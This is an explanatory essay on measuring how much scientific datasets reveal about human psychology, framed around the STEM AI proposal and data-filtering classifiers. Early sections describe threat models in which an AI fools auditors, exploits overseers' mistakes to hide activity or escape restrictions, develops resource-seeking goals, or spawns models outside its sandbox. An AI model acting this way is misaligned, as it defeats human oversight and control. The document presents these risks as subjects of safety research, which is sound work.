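# Measuring how much a scientific dataset reveals about human psychology

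## Why anyone would measure human psychology in science data

Scientific datasets differ in how much they reveal about human psychology. A table of reaction rates for a bacterial enzyme contains almost nothing about how people think, while a set of psychiatric interviews is almost entirely about it. Scientists have rarely had a reason to measure this difference, but one has come from AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Some AI safety researchers propose training capable systems on science while keeping them from learning how people think and behave. To do this, they must decide which sciences to include, based on each field's entanglement, meaning how much learning the field also teaches about human psychology. People currently judge entanglement by intuition.

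### How a language model learns from its data

The systems in question are often language models, programs that learn to predict text. A developer cuts a large body of text into tokens (words and pieces of words) and has the model guess each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every candidate. Its loss on a passage of N tokens is its average surprise at the tokens that actually came:

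loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

Loss is measured in bits. A token the model gave probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a token it gave 1/8 has a loss of three, so a lower loss means better prediction. During pretraining, the long first stage, an algorithm works through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller collection chosen for a purpose, such as the papers of one scientific field or a set of good answers to users' questions.

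A model learns about human psychology as a by-product of pretraining, because ordinary text records what people said, wanted and did next, and a model that predicts people well has a lower loss on that text. How much more it learns about psychology from one science therefore depends on what else it has read. The field corpus is the collected texts or data of the science under test, and the base corpus is the data the model trains on before or alongside it.

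### The case for building some systems without human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant published *Thoughts on Human Models* in February 2019. Kumar worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI summarised the piece in its *February 2019 Newsletter* as a call for safety researchers to begin prioritising approaches that work well without human models.

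A human model is whatever in an AI system lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. Some are built deliberately. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trains small models on Psych-101, a public dataset of people's trial-by-trial responses in published psychology experiments, to predict what participants do in the laboratory. Most human models are by-products of other training. A system that learns from people's approval acquires one, and so, to some degree, does any language model trained on enough web text. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that such a model captures how people evaluate things, including their approval of whatever looks good at a glance, and that this can differ from what people would want on reflection.

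The main worry in "Thoughts on Human Models" concerns audits. Suppose a very capable system designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its operators first run it on made-up cities, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. The paper argues that whether the operators should now trust the system depends on whether it models people. A system that knows only about transit can hardly produce a design that looks good unless the design is good, but one that also knows what people approve of could make a bad design look good.

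Suppose that half of the designs a system might propose are good, and that every good design looks good to the auditors. If one bad design in ten also looks good, a design that passes the audit is good with probability 0.50/(0.50 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. If the system has learned what pleases auditors and nine bad designs in ten look good, the probability falls to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.45), or about 53 per cent, barely higher than the 50 per cent chance before the audit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the material. They concede that keeping the system ignorant of people does not remove the problem entirely. Operators who reject flawed designs and then repair the system will, over many rounds, tend to select for designs that fool them, although this pressure is weaker because it acts less often.

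Bugs are the other main concern. A system's behaviour depends on what it knows, and a bug changes that dependence in ways nobody intended. Wrong behaviour seems more dangerous when it depends on human preferences. In a toy case, reversing the sign of an objective does less harm in a system that solves abstract puzzles than in one whose goal refers to what people want. OpenAI ran into a small instance of this while fine-tuning its language model GPT-2 on people's ratings. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed a second term, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced nothing else. A model with no access to human ratings could also have failed, but it would have been unlikely to fail in that way.

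A system that wanted to hide its activity or escape its restrictions could use a psychological model of its overseers to manipulate them, by working out which mistakes they make and which loopholes they overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant add that an accurate record of people's values gives hostile actors something to threaten. They also suggest that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

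Two statements in *Thoughts on Human Models* matter most for measurement because they use the term mutual information, which is roughly how much an observer learns about one thing by knowing another. The first is that human modelling increases the mutual information between a system's outputs and its auditors' judgement, which makes the audit less independent. The second is that if the builders make an error, they are better off when the mutual information between the system's knowledge and human preferences is low. Neither statement mentions datasets or includes a procedure for computing mutual information. Applying them to datasets is an inference, though a short one, because a developer who cannot yet inspect what a system knows can still choose its training data.

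In a recorded conversation of February 2021, Garrabrant said that he had not meant mutual information as the metric for deciding whether a system models people, only that a workable check would share some intuition with it. In the discussion afterwards, Donald Hobson suggested using mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts about the universe. This would exclude knowledge of gravity, which helps predict human behaviour because people avoid cliffs, but which nobody would want to count.

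### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, turned the idea into a training proposal called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses transparency tools, methods for reading what goes on inside a model, to check that it is not reasoning about anything outside those subjects. The hope is to get a powerful problem-solver that is far less able to trick people than one that holds complex models of their behaviour.

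Hubinger expects that even without modelling humans, the best possible STEM problem-solvers would develop goals at odds with people, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and control. The lack of human models might make it easier to stop such goals from forming in practice, partly because modelling an agent such as a human makes a model more likely to become agent-like itself. He also notes that the sandbox could fail, because a model that considers only its own problems could create other models that consider things outside them.

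Hubinger thinks an AI for science could bring very large economic gains through work on protein folding and nanotechnology, and might help to cure major illnesses. But it could not help researchers align later AI systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans at all. He worries that the result could be a world with much more powerful technology and no better understanding of how to control AI.

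Developing cures requires data on patients, and this data can reveal human psychology because patients have habits, fears and opinions about their treatment. A corpus of pure mathematics raises few such concerns.

Nobody has yet built a general model of this kind. Ho (2026), in *Daedalus*, judges that the promise of a model able to learn and reason across the natural sciences "remains unfulfilled". The closest existing work comes from projects that don't focus on human models. The Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) describes the research team Polymathic AI, which aims to build models that apply across disciplines. One of its projects models active regions on the surface of the sun. A model probably learns almost nothing about psychology from solar data, but that doesn't help much with the harder choice of which life sciences to include.

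### Implicit human models

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about the human motives behind them. A transit network exists for human passengers, so its specification describes them to some extent. Puzzles carry information about whoever set them, especially if the setter designed them to resemble problems that people care about. A system could thus acquire an unintended, implicit human model from data that never mentions a person.

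Scientific data can also carry information about people. Plant geneticists have studied wheat, rice and maize far more closely than most wild grasses, and the imbalance reflects what people eat and what governments fund. Research papers carry more of this information because their writers hedge, anticipate reviewers and try to persuade. How much a learner could extract from any of this is unknown, and the amount may be trivial. But a measurement can't rely only on searching for words about people, because some of these signals contain no such words.

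One reader of the 2019 piece suggested that only quantum field theory, and perhaps not even that, counts as knowledge free of human influence, and proposed it as a benchmark for noticing where human modelling enters. Another replied that the aim was to avoid particular hazards, and that a standard only fundamental physics can meet is the wrong one. A ranking therefore needs something near zero at the bottom and a definition of psychology narrow enough that most of science does not fail automatically. Kumar and Garrabrant also treat human modelling as a matter of degree. They expect an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment to be significantly less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

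### Shah's objection and Garrabrant's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was at DeepMind by the time of the 2021 conversation, thinks the proposal would sacrifice too much usefulness. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. The most useful systems are those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system that knows in detail what people want understands people well, and the proposal is to avoid building such systems. Avoiding human models therefore limits how useful a system can be, and developers would have to accept that limit while competitors did not. Shah thought developers might accept it if one of them were far ahead of everyone else, which he considered particularly unlikely, or if there were strong global coordination, on which he had no firm view.

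He also questioned the argument from audits. An audit checks whether the output matches human preferences, so a system that passes must hold some information about those preferences. But he accepted the point about manipulation.

Garrabrant replied mainly that work on AI without human models is neglected. He thought most practical safety proposals depend on human modelling, either because people supply the feedback or because the system has to work out what people want. He argued that working with human models and working without them carry different kinds of risk, and that both deserve some effort. He thought three claims were unlikely to all be true, but likely enough to deserve attention: that an AI could do powerful scientific work without human models, that this might be safer, and that it might be enough to get the world through the dangerous period. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic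 about each claim, and guessed that the rival approach of having people closely oversee the system's reasoning was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

By then Garrabrant had also changed his main reason, and was now concerned with whether overseers could tell good behaviour from bad. He thought that with enough effort they might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he had no hope that they could distinguish a system modelling people for legitimate purposes from one preparing to manipulate them. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how good oversight will become, which is still unknown.

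*The Scientist AI*, from the nonprofit research organisation LawZero, takes the opposite approach to STEM AI. It proposes a system that has no goals and only makes predictions, about everything from the motion of particles to the behaviour of people and other AIs. Such a system could serve as a guardrail by estimating whether an action would harm people. A model with no information about human psychology would struggle to do that, which illustrates Shah's point about usefulness.

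Shah and Garrabrant nonetheless agree on enough to make measurement worth attempting, even for someone who rejects STEM AI. Shah preferred to rate human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10, and held that a system's place on it depends mainly on the task. Designing better transistors sits near the low end, and sales and marketing sit near the high end. For that reason, he favoured steering AI towards science and manufacturing. Anyone who accepts this much would find it useful to know where each science falls on the scale.

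### The usual ordering of the life sciences

Most people with some knowledge of the life sciences would probably rank them in a similar order on such a scale. The table gives this order from low to high, with plausible reasons for it. The order is based on intuition and has no experimental support.

| Field | What its data mostly record | Where human psychology might enter |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme chemistry | Reaction rates, structures, binding strengths | The choice of which enzymes to study |
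| Plant genetics | Genomes, crosses, crop traits | Breeders' aims and consumers' tastes |
| Infectious disease | Pathogens, transmission, treatment | Contact, travel, sexual behaviour, refusal of vaccines |
| Immunology | Cells, antibodies, clinical trials | Patients' reports of symptoms, stress, placebo responses |
| Neuroscience | Neurons, circuits, brain activity | Perception, memory, emotion, decisions |
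| Psychiatry | Symptoms, diagnoses, treatment | People's own accounts of their thoughts and moods |

The two ends of this ranking look secure, but the middle does not, and even the order of infectious disease and immunology is doubtful. An epidemiologist who models how a population responds to a lockdown is studying behaviour, whereas much of immunology concerns cells in a dish. No published study appears to have ranked these fields by how much a model can learn about people from them.

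A measurement would have to show how far apart fields are in what they reveal about human psychology. Ranking them does not show whether immunology is close to plant genetics or most of the way to neuroscience, and a developer deciding which fields to permit needs to know that. The measurement would also have to account for variety within each field. Neuroscience includes studies of squid ion channels as well as brain scans of people making moral choices, and psychiatry includes a good deal of receptor chemistry, so a sensible boundary might divide several fields.

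A dataset's effect on a model is a separate problem from its subject matter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), removing harmful knowledge from pretraining data shows promise, but it remains uncertain how specific characteristics of the data influence the emergence of new capabilities. Early evidence suggests that removal works better against complex harmful behaviours, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Like offensive text, traces of human psychology turn up almost everywhere, so they may be harder to keep out than specialised weapons knowledge.

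A field's score could also depend on the model's earlier training data. A model pretrained on novels and web forums might gain little from psychiatry journals because its training data already covered most of their psychology, while a model pretrained on mathematics could conceivably learn something about people from the discussion sections of papers on maize.

A field's size also matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model learns one unit of psychology per thousand papers from one field, which has a million papers, and a hundred units per thousand from another, which has ten thousand. Each field would contribute a thousand units if every paper added something new. Papers repeat one another, so the true totals would be smaller, and the larger field would probably lose more to repetition.

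## What the measured quantity is

Mutual information, the term that Kumar and Garrabrant used for the overlap between a system's knowledge and human preferences, has an exact definition in the theory of communication that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. The entropy of an uncertain quantity Y, written H(Y), is the average surprise, in bits, of someone who knows how probable each value is and then learns which one occurred. A yes-or-no answer that could equally well go either way has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X lowers this entropy on average:

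I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose half of a clinic's patients accept a vaccine, so that H(Y) is one bit. If 80 per cent of the older half accept it and only 20 per cent of the younger half do, then 0.72 bits of entropy remain for someone who knows a patient's age group. Age group therefore carries 0.28 bits of information about acceptance.

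To measure entanglement this way, X would have to be a scientific dataset and Y human psychology. The formula does not fit a single dataset, and it does not account for how hard the information is to extract.

### A dataset is not a random variable

Shannon's formula applies to random variables, which are quantities that take different values with definite probabilities. Age group is a random variable because it varies from patient to patient, but the published literature on wheat genetics exists only once. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Shannon's approach assumes that objects come from a known random source, and only the characteristics of that source determine how to encode them.

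In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, Kolmogorov (1968) accepted that engineers could treat a flow of congratulatory telegrams as a random source, since there are many telegrams and they have little to do with one another. But he doubted that it meant anything to ask how much information *War and Peace* contains, because nobody can say which other novels were possible or how probable each one was. The literature of a scientific field raises the same difficulty. A developer could imagine many possible versions of the wheat literature, each written by people with a slightly different psychology, but would have to invent a probability for each, and the result would mostly reflect those invented probabilities.

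### An encrypted textbook

Suppose someone encrypts a psychology textbook with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key can be public. Anyone with unlimited computing time could recover the original from the scrambled text, so the scrambled text has exactly as much mutual information with human behaviour as the readable book does. But a language model trained on the scrambled text would learn nothing about people.

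*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) uses RSA encryption to criticise the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. Decrypting a message therefore adds no information in Shannon's sense, even though it lets someone read it. Scientific data can present a less extreme version of this problem. A table of raw eye movements and a paragraph explaining what the participants were looking for might contain much the same information about attention, but a model that learns from text would probably learn far more from the paragraph.

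### Algorithmic information

Kolmogorov defined information for single objects. The complexity of an object y, written K(y), is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y given x as input. The information that x conveys about y is then K(y) − K(y|x). Kolmogorov's example was a map, which conveys a good deal about a region of the earth's surface, although the microscopic structure of its paper conveys nothing about the ground. In principle, this definition could be applied with a field corpus as x and a file of human responses as y, without inventing probabilities.

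Under this definition, changing the programming language can change the answer by a constant. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits, which hardly matters for a novel. It could matter for an enzyme chemistry dataset, where the amount of information about people might be very small.

The larger problem is that no program can compute K. No general method can tell whether a program will ever finish, so we cannot always rule out a shorter program that would eventually produce the same output. K also ignores how much computation a program needs, as Kolmogorov acknowledged. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) gives the example of the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1, which takes a few words to describe but a great deal of computation to find. The encrypted textbook would still count in full, because a short program could decrypt it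 given enough time.

Kolmogorov planned to study a version that limited the difficulty of running the program, but he published no further papers on it. Semenov and colleagues suggest that he may have stopped because the answer depends on the type of computer, and because attempts to prove anything about it soon run into unsolved problems in the theory of computation.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies a time limit of this kind to machine learning. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset within a fixed time, it selects the one that minimises the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of that program is the dataset's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a time-limited learner can extract. The output of a good cipher has almost no epiplexity, because it looks like noise to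 such a learner. But epiplexity counts structure of every kind, so it cannot rank the sciences by entanglement. A large archive of protein structures, for example, could have high epiplexity and contain nothing about people.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues put the limits of the learner into Shannon's formula instead. They begin with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the learner may use. This might be every model obtainable by fine-tuning a particular language model. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise at Y that any member of V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The V-information from X to Y, also called usable information, is the difference:

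I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's mutual information. With a realistic V, the encrypted textbook's usable information is close to zero, and decrypting the textbook raises it. The arrow shows direction, which matters because a computer can easily encrypt a message with a public key but cannot easily recover the message from the ciphertext. Usable information is therefore high from message to ciphertext and low in reverse.

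*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) shows how to estimate the usable information X contains about Y with two fine-tuned models. One learns to predict Y from X. The other receives a blank in place of X, so it can learn only how common each value of Y is. The estimate is the second model's average surprisal on new examples minus the first's, where surprisal is higher when a model gives the correct Y a lower probability. In a dataset of messages that people had labelled as hate speech or not, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT, a widely used language model, could use to predict the labels. A high estimate can therefore rest on a crude cue, and the same could happen with a test of psychology.

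However, V-information concerns the input a predictor receives when it makes a prediction. In a psychology study, this input, X, might be a participant's age or the wording of a question, which differ from one response to the next. A field corpus is not attached to any particular response. The model trains on it beforehand and must later predict responses without it. V-information can therefore measure how much the wording of a question reveals about the answer, but not how much training on ten thousand immunology papers would improve the model's predictions.

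A corpus changes V, the set of predictors. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could restrict this set to the predictors that a given training procedure can reach, and a developer who adds a field corpus changes which predictors those are. V-information is never negative, because V must include predictors that ignore X. This guarantee does not extend to the effect of a corpus, because a model trained on the corpus cannot ignore it in the same way, and some training makes a model worse at other tasks.

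### Description length

The description length of a dataset is the number of bits needed to transmit it, including any model used to compress it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) explains this with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have a list of inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If their shared model gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, the label's surprisal under the model. Bob needs the model too, so the total must include the bits used to describe it.

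Online coding is one way to account for this. Alice sends Bob a small block of uncompressed labels. They each train an identical model on that block, and Alice uses the model to compress the next one. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until Bob has the full set. The total message length depends on both how quickly the model learns and how accurate it becomes. A model that finds the pattern after a hundred examples gives a shorter total than one that needs ten thousand, even if both end up equally accurate.

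In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) used online coding to study HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs. They found that breaking the questions into simpler ones shortened the description length, with most of the benefit coming before the model had learned the task well. Some earlier studies, which looked only at final performance, had concluded that breaking them up helped little.

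Voita and Titov designed their method for probes, small predictors that test what a model's internal activations contain. The same method could compare a model trained on a base corpus with one also trained on a field corpus, using human responses in place of the labels. It would detect a field's benefit even if the field did not improve the model's immediate predictions of people but helped it learn faster from a few examples of their behaviour. That could matter for a system that interacts with people only after its training is finished.

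### Psychology gain

The most direct measure for a field corpus keeps the subtraction in V-information but puts the corpus into training. Let L(B) be a model's average surprise at held-out human responses after training on a base corpus B, and let L(B+F) be the same after training on B together with a field corpus F. The psychology gain of F over B is:

psychology gain = L(B) − L(B+F)

To measure the gain, a researcher collects responses that people gave in experiments or surveys, such as which of two gambles each participant chose, and keeps them out of the training data. The researcher trains one model on B and another of the same design on B+F, and computes each model's loss on those responses. The gain is the difference between the two losses, in bits per response. Part of the gain may come from learning more about language rather than about people, so the comparison needs a control,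 such as a model trained on B plus an equal amount of text from a field with little psychology in it.

The gain depends heavily on the base corpus. Suppose a model trained mostly on mathematics and engineering has an average surprise of 0.95 bits on two-way choices, where a coin flip would have one bit. Adding psychiatry papers lowers its surprise to 0.89 bits, a gain of 0.06. A second model, whose base corpus includes novels and web forums, starts at 0.860 bits, and the same papers lower its surprise only to 0.855. The first model's gain is twelve times as large. If each model were well calibrated and equally confident about every choice, the papers would raise the share of correct predictions from about 63 to 69 per cent for the first model, and by less than half a percentage point for the second.

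The order of two fields can also change. All the numbers in the table below are invented. The second field consists of laboratory studies of perception, which novels and forums rarely cover.

| Training data | Surprise over poor base | Gain | Surprise over rich base | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base corpus alone | 0.950 | – | 0.860 | – |
| With psychiatry papers | 0.890 | 0.060 | 0.855 | 0.005 |
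| With perception studies | 0.920 | 0.030 | 0.840 | 0.020 |

Psychiatry ranks first when measured against the poor base, and perception research ranks first against the rich one. Both rankings are correct, each for a particular model. For a system like Hubinger's STEM AI, the relevant base is the rest of the science that the developer plans to include, so measurements that start from an ordinary web-trained model could be misleading. Ranking whole corpora can also give a different order from ranking by gain per word, because corpora differ in size.

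### Evidence that the base matters

Kolmogorov noticed a similar dependence in experiments at Moscow State University, where people guessed how literary texts would continue. The results gave an upper estimate of how unpredictable the texts were, but only relative to what the guessers already knew about the language, style and content. One participant, N. G. Rychkov, guessed much better than some of the others. Most estimates fell between 0.9 and 1.4 bits per character.

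Experiments on language models support the same conclusion, although none of them measured predictions of human behaviour. Perez and colleagues found that answers to simpler questions shortened the description length more for a model trained from scratch than for one of the same design already trained on ordinary text.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which nobody gave check (an attack on the king that a player must answer at once). They then tested the models on the first check in each of a set of new games. In 65 to 68 per cent of games, the legal reply that the models ranked highest was the one the player had made, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on checks. Games with checks would seem to add very little by this measure, but the models trained without them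 were much less reliable at distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones. This was tested on pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other. The largest model trained without checks ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 78 per cent of pairs, compared with at least 93 per cent for models trained on checks.

Marosi and Antal call the contribution of the remaining data "corpus support" and express it relative to what the skill's own examples add. Corpus support fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015 as their chess models improved, so the gap left by the missing examples widened. Better general training made the data less valuable in the psychiatry example, but it does not always have that effect.

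Training on two fields together can also help a model more than the sum of their separate gains. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, compared 52 openly available language models whose developers had documented their training data. Code and science had the strongest positive interaction, followed closely by code and mathematics. Books and encyclopedias appeared to slow progress on coding tests. These estimates come mostly from comparing existing models, so they show associations and do not prove causation. Still, a field with almost no psychology gain of its own could conceivably help a model learn from another field, and measuring fields one at a time would miss this.

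*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for a ranking. It measured the effects of two deliberate changes to a corpus using four saved versions of a reference model. The measurements varied in size and some became negative, but the direction of each change's effect stayed the same. If psychology gain behaved this way, a ranking might stay the same under a different base model even if the values changed. Nobody appears to have tested this for the life sciences.

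### From explained variance to bits

Psychologists often report how well a model predicts people as R², the share of the variation in responses that the model accounts for. If responses follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, R² converts to bits:

information = −½ · log₂(1 − R²)

The formula follows from the entropy of a normal distribution, which is ½ · log₂(2πe × variance). A model that explains a share R² of the variance leaves 1 − R² unexplained. Subtracting the entropy of the unexplained part from the entropy of the responses cancels everything except that share, leaving −½ · log₂(1 − R²) bits per response. An R² of 0.10 gives about 0.08 bits, 0.50 gives half a bit, and 0.75 gives one bit.

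To calculate a psychology gain, the researcher applies the formula before and after adding the field and takes the difference. If the field raises R² on held-out responses from 0.20 to 0.28, the gain is ½ · log₂(0.80/0.72), or about 0.08 bits. The same increase in R² adds more bits when R² starts higher. Going from 0.10 to 0.20 adds about 0.08 bits, but going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds about 0.16, because the second increase removes a larger share of the remaining variation.

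The formula also assumes that the model's uncertainty is correct. Xu and colleagues derive a different relation for linear predictors with a fixed uncertainty. Their usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the responses, so it depends on the units used to record them. The formula also assumes normality, but ratings on a five-point scale are not normally distributed. Where a model gives a probability for each possible response, it is safer to compute the surprise directly from those probabilities.

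### Four kinds of psychological knowledge

Psychology gain can use any set of held-out responses, and the choice determines what kind of knowledge it measures. At least four kinds of knowledge could rank the sciences differently. The last column of the table is conjecture.

| What the model learns | Example of a held-out question | Where it might learn this |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook facts | What is confirmation bias? | Reviews in psychiatry and neuroscience |
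| Average behaviour of groups | What share of parents will refuse a new vaccine? | Epidemiology |
| Choices of individuals | Will this patient, who missed two appointments, attend the next? | Records of clinical trials |
| Beliefs and intentions | Where does the nurse think the drug is, and why is she looking there? | Psychiatric interviews and case histories |

Knowing how a group behaves on average gives only limited information about individuals. If 70 per cent of people choose the safer of two gambles, a model that uses only this percentage has an average surprise of 0.88 bits per choice, just 0.12 bits better than a coin flip. To do better, it must use differences between people. A high R² for the average responses of groups therefore cannot be compared with an R² for individual responses. A model might explain 90 per cent of the variation in average ratings between questions but only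 10 per cent of the variation in individual ratings.

Predicting a choice also differs from working out the beliefs behind it. A model might correctly predict that a nurse will open the left-hand cupboard because nurses usually do. To predict where she will look after a colleague secretly moves the drug, it has to track where she believes the drug is. A researcher can test this with situations in which the person's belief is false, so that a prediction based only on the facts would be wrong.

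The argument about manipulation in *Thoughts on Human Models* depends mainly on this last kind of knowledge, because the manipulation it describes relies on inferring what overseers have overlooked. Predicting the choices of particular people would also help, because an overseer may not behave like the average person.

The argument about audits requires only knowledge of what most auditors approve of, so the average behaviour of groups matters there. Textbook facts matter least. A model could define confirmation bias perfectly and still fail to exploit it in an operator, although knowing the definition might help it learn to. Facts are also the easiest kind of knowledge to test, and a ranking built on them could put a handbook of psychiatric drugs above a set of interviews with patients, the reverse of the order the safety argument requires. A safety ranking should therefore give most weight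 to inferring beliefs and intentions, and show the gain for each kind of knowledge separately.

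## Classifiers that flag human-related text

The way to estimate how much psychology a field's papers contain that takes the least compute is to count the human-related text in them. A researcher decides what counts as human-related, trains a classifier (a program that labels a document or word as belonging to a topic or not) to recognise it, and reports the share of each field's text that it flags. This requires no training run on the field itself. But the flagged share describes only the text, while psychology gain also depends on what the model already knows, so the share is useful only if fields with more flagged text also teach a model more about people.

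Nobody appears to have built a classifier that flags text related to human psychology. Developers have built similar classifiers to remove text about hazardous topics from training data, and two teams have described theirs in enough detail for others to copy.

### Keyword rules followed by a trained classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a language model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons, so they had to find that material among about 410 million web documents. They started with an expert-curated collection of 24,453 papers close to the dangerous topics and 66,360 papers on general biology, all from PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature.

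The researchers first built a list of keywords. A language model went through 15,231 of the weapons-related papers and extracted scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text, and a second pass checked that each term was relevant on its own. They kept a term only if weapons-related papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in the labelled collection. The final list had 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "phage library". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up 91.58 per cent of the web documents, passed without further checks.

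The rest could go to a trained classifier. O'Brien and colleagues made one by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a language model suited to sorting text, on 198,184 labelled documents. The expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge might also appear in lectures or exam questions, so the team had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added about 75,000 web pages that another model had labelled. The classifier scores each document and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. It processes long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk exceeds the threshold.

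This last rule is reasonable for a filter but would distort a measurement. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of chunks would wrongly flag 1 per cent of one-chunk papers and nearly 4 per cent of four-chunk papers. A field that publishes long reviews would then appear more human-related than one that publishes short reports.

To adapt the design to psychology, a researcher would replace the weapons-related papers with studies of human thought and behaviour, and the general biology with papers from fields such as enzyme chemistry. PubMed's existing subject labels could supply many of the examples. The keyword stage would probably work badly for psychology. It works for virology because virologists use words that are rare elsewhere, and O'Brien and colleagues told their language model to leave out common English words. In psychology, the same instruction would produce keywords like "confirmation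 bias", and a filter using them would miss a sentence such as "she agreed because she did not want to disappoint the doctor", which contains no technical term but reveals more about people.

A researcher who only wants to measure a dataset could skip the keyword filter. It saves computing time but limits the pipeline's accuracy, because the classifier never examines documents that the filter has cleared. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors. A field corpus of a million papers has roughly 400 times fewer documents, so the classifier could process every paper.

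### Labelling single words

A scientific paper often discusses psychology in only one paragraph, which a label for the whole document cannot show. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labeled individual tokens instead. They targeted medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show much dangerous ability.

Labelling millions of tokens by hand would be slow, so Rathi and Radford took the labels from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, attached to a language model, that breaks down the model's internal activity at each token into a few active features out of many thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable subject. The autoencoder they used had about 16,000 features and was attached to Google's model Gemma 2 9B. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another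 judged whether the description was medical. After discarding features whose descriptions fitted poorly, they had 600 medical features.

A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. A token next to a medical one also counts if any of the 600 features responds to it at all, and this step repeats until it labels no more tokens. The label can therefore cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

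Running Gemma over an entire training corpus would take too much computation, so Rathi and Radford trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels, using 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents. Whether "virus" is a medical word depends on the text on both sides of it, so they trained two small language models, one that predicts text from left to right and one that predicts it from right to left, and fitted a simple linear predictor to the activations of both. The largest version, with 224 million parameters, had an F1 score of 0.894 on web text. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are correct with the share of medical tokens the classifier finds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The score measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

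They also trained a document classifier on labels from a large language model, and its F1 score was 0.941. The two scores come from different tasks and labels, so they cannot be used to judge which kind of classifier would measure a corpus better. The distribution of medical text is more informative. Only about 23 per cent of documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37 per cent of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

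Token labels are better than document labels for measuring how much of a dataset is human-related. Suppose a tenth of the papers in one field deal entirely with patients' decisions, while every paper in another field has a single paragraph about them, making up 2 per cent of its words. A perfect token classifier would flag 10 per cent of the text in the first field and 2 per cent in the second. A document classifier would flag 10 per cent of the papers in the first field, but could flag anywhere from none to all of those in the second, depending on its threshold.

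The autoencoder method might not work as well for psychology as for medicine. Rathi and Radford warn that in harder subjects, autoencoders trained on small models may lack the features needed for accurate labels. They also found that classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are easier to produce, were only slightly worse at identifying individual medical tokens. A researcher could therefore have a strong language model label sentences as human-related or not, and train a token classifier on those labels.

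### Deciding what counts as human-related

Both designs require a definition of the text to flag before any data is collected. Rathi and Radford took theirs mostly from the topics in medical question sets. Their definition includes diagnosis, immunology, virology and neurology, and excludes psychiatry, psychology, epidemiology and animal behaviour. This makes sense for clinical medicine, but if a researcher ran their classifier unchanged over the six life-science fields, it would probably rank immunology near the top and psychiatry near the bottom.

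A definition of psychology has to settle whether several borderline kinds of text count. The examples here are invented, and the last column gives a judgement on each.

| Kind of text | Example | What it could teach about psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | "The femoral artery supplies the thigh." | Almost nothing |
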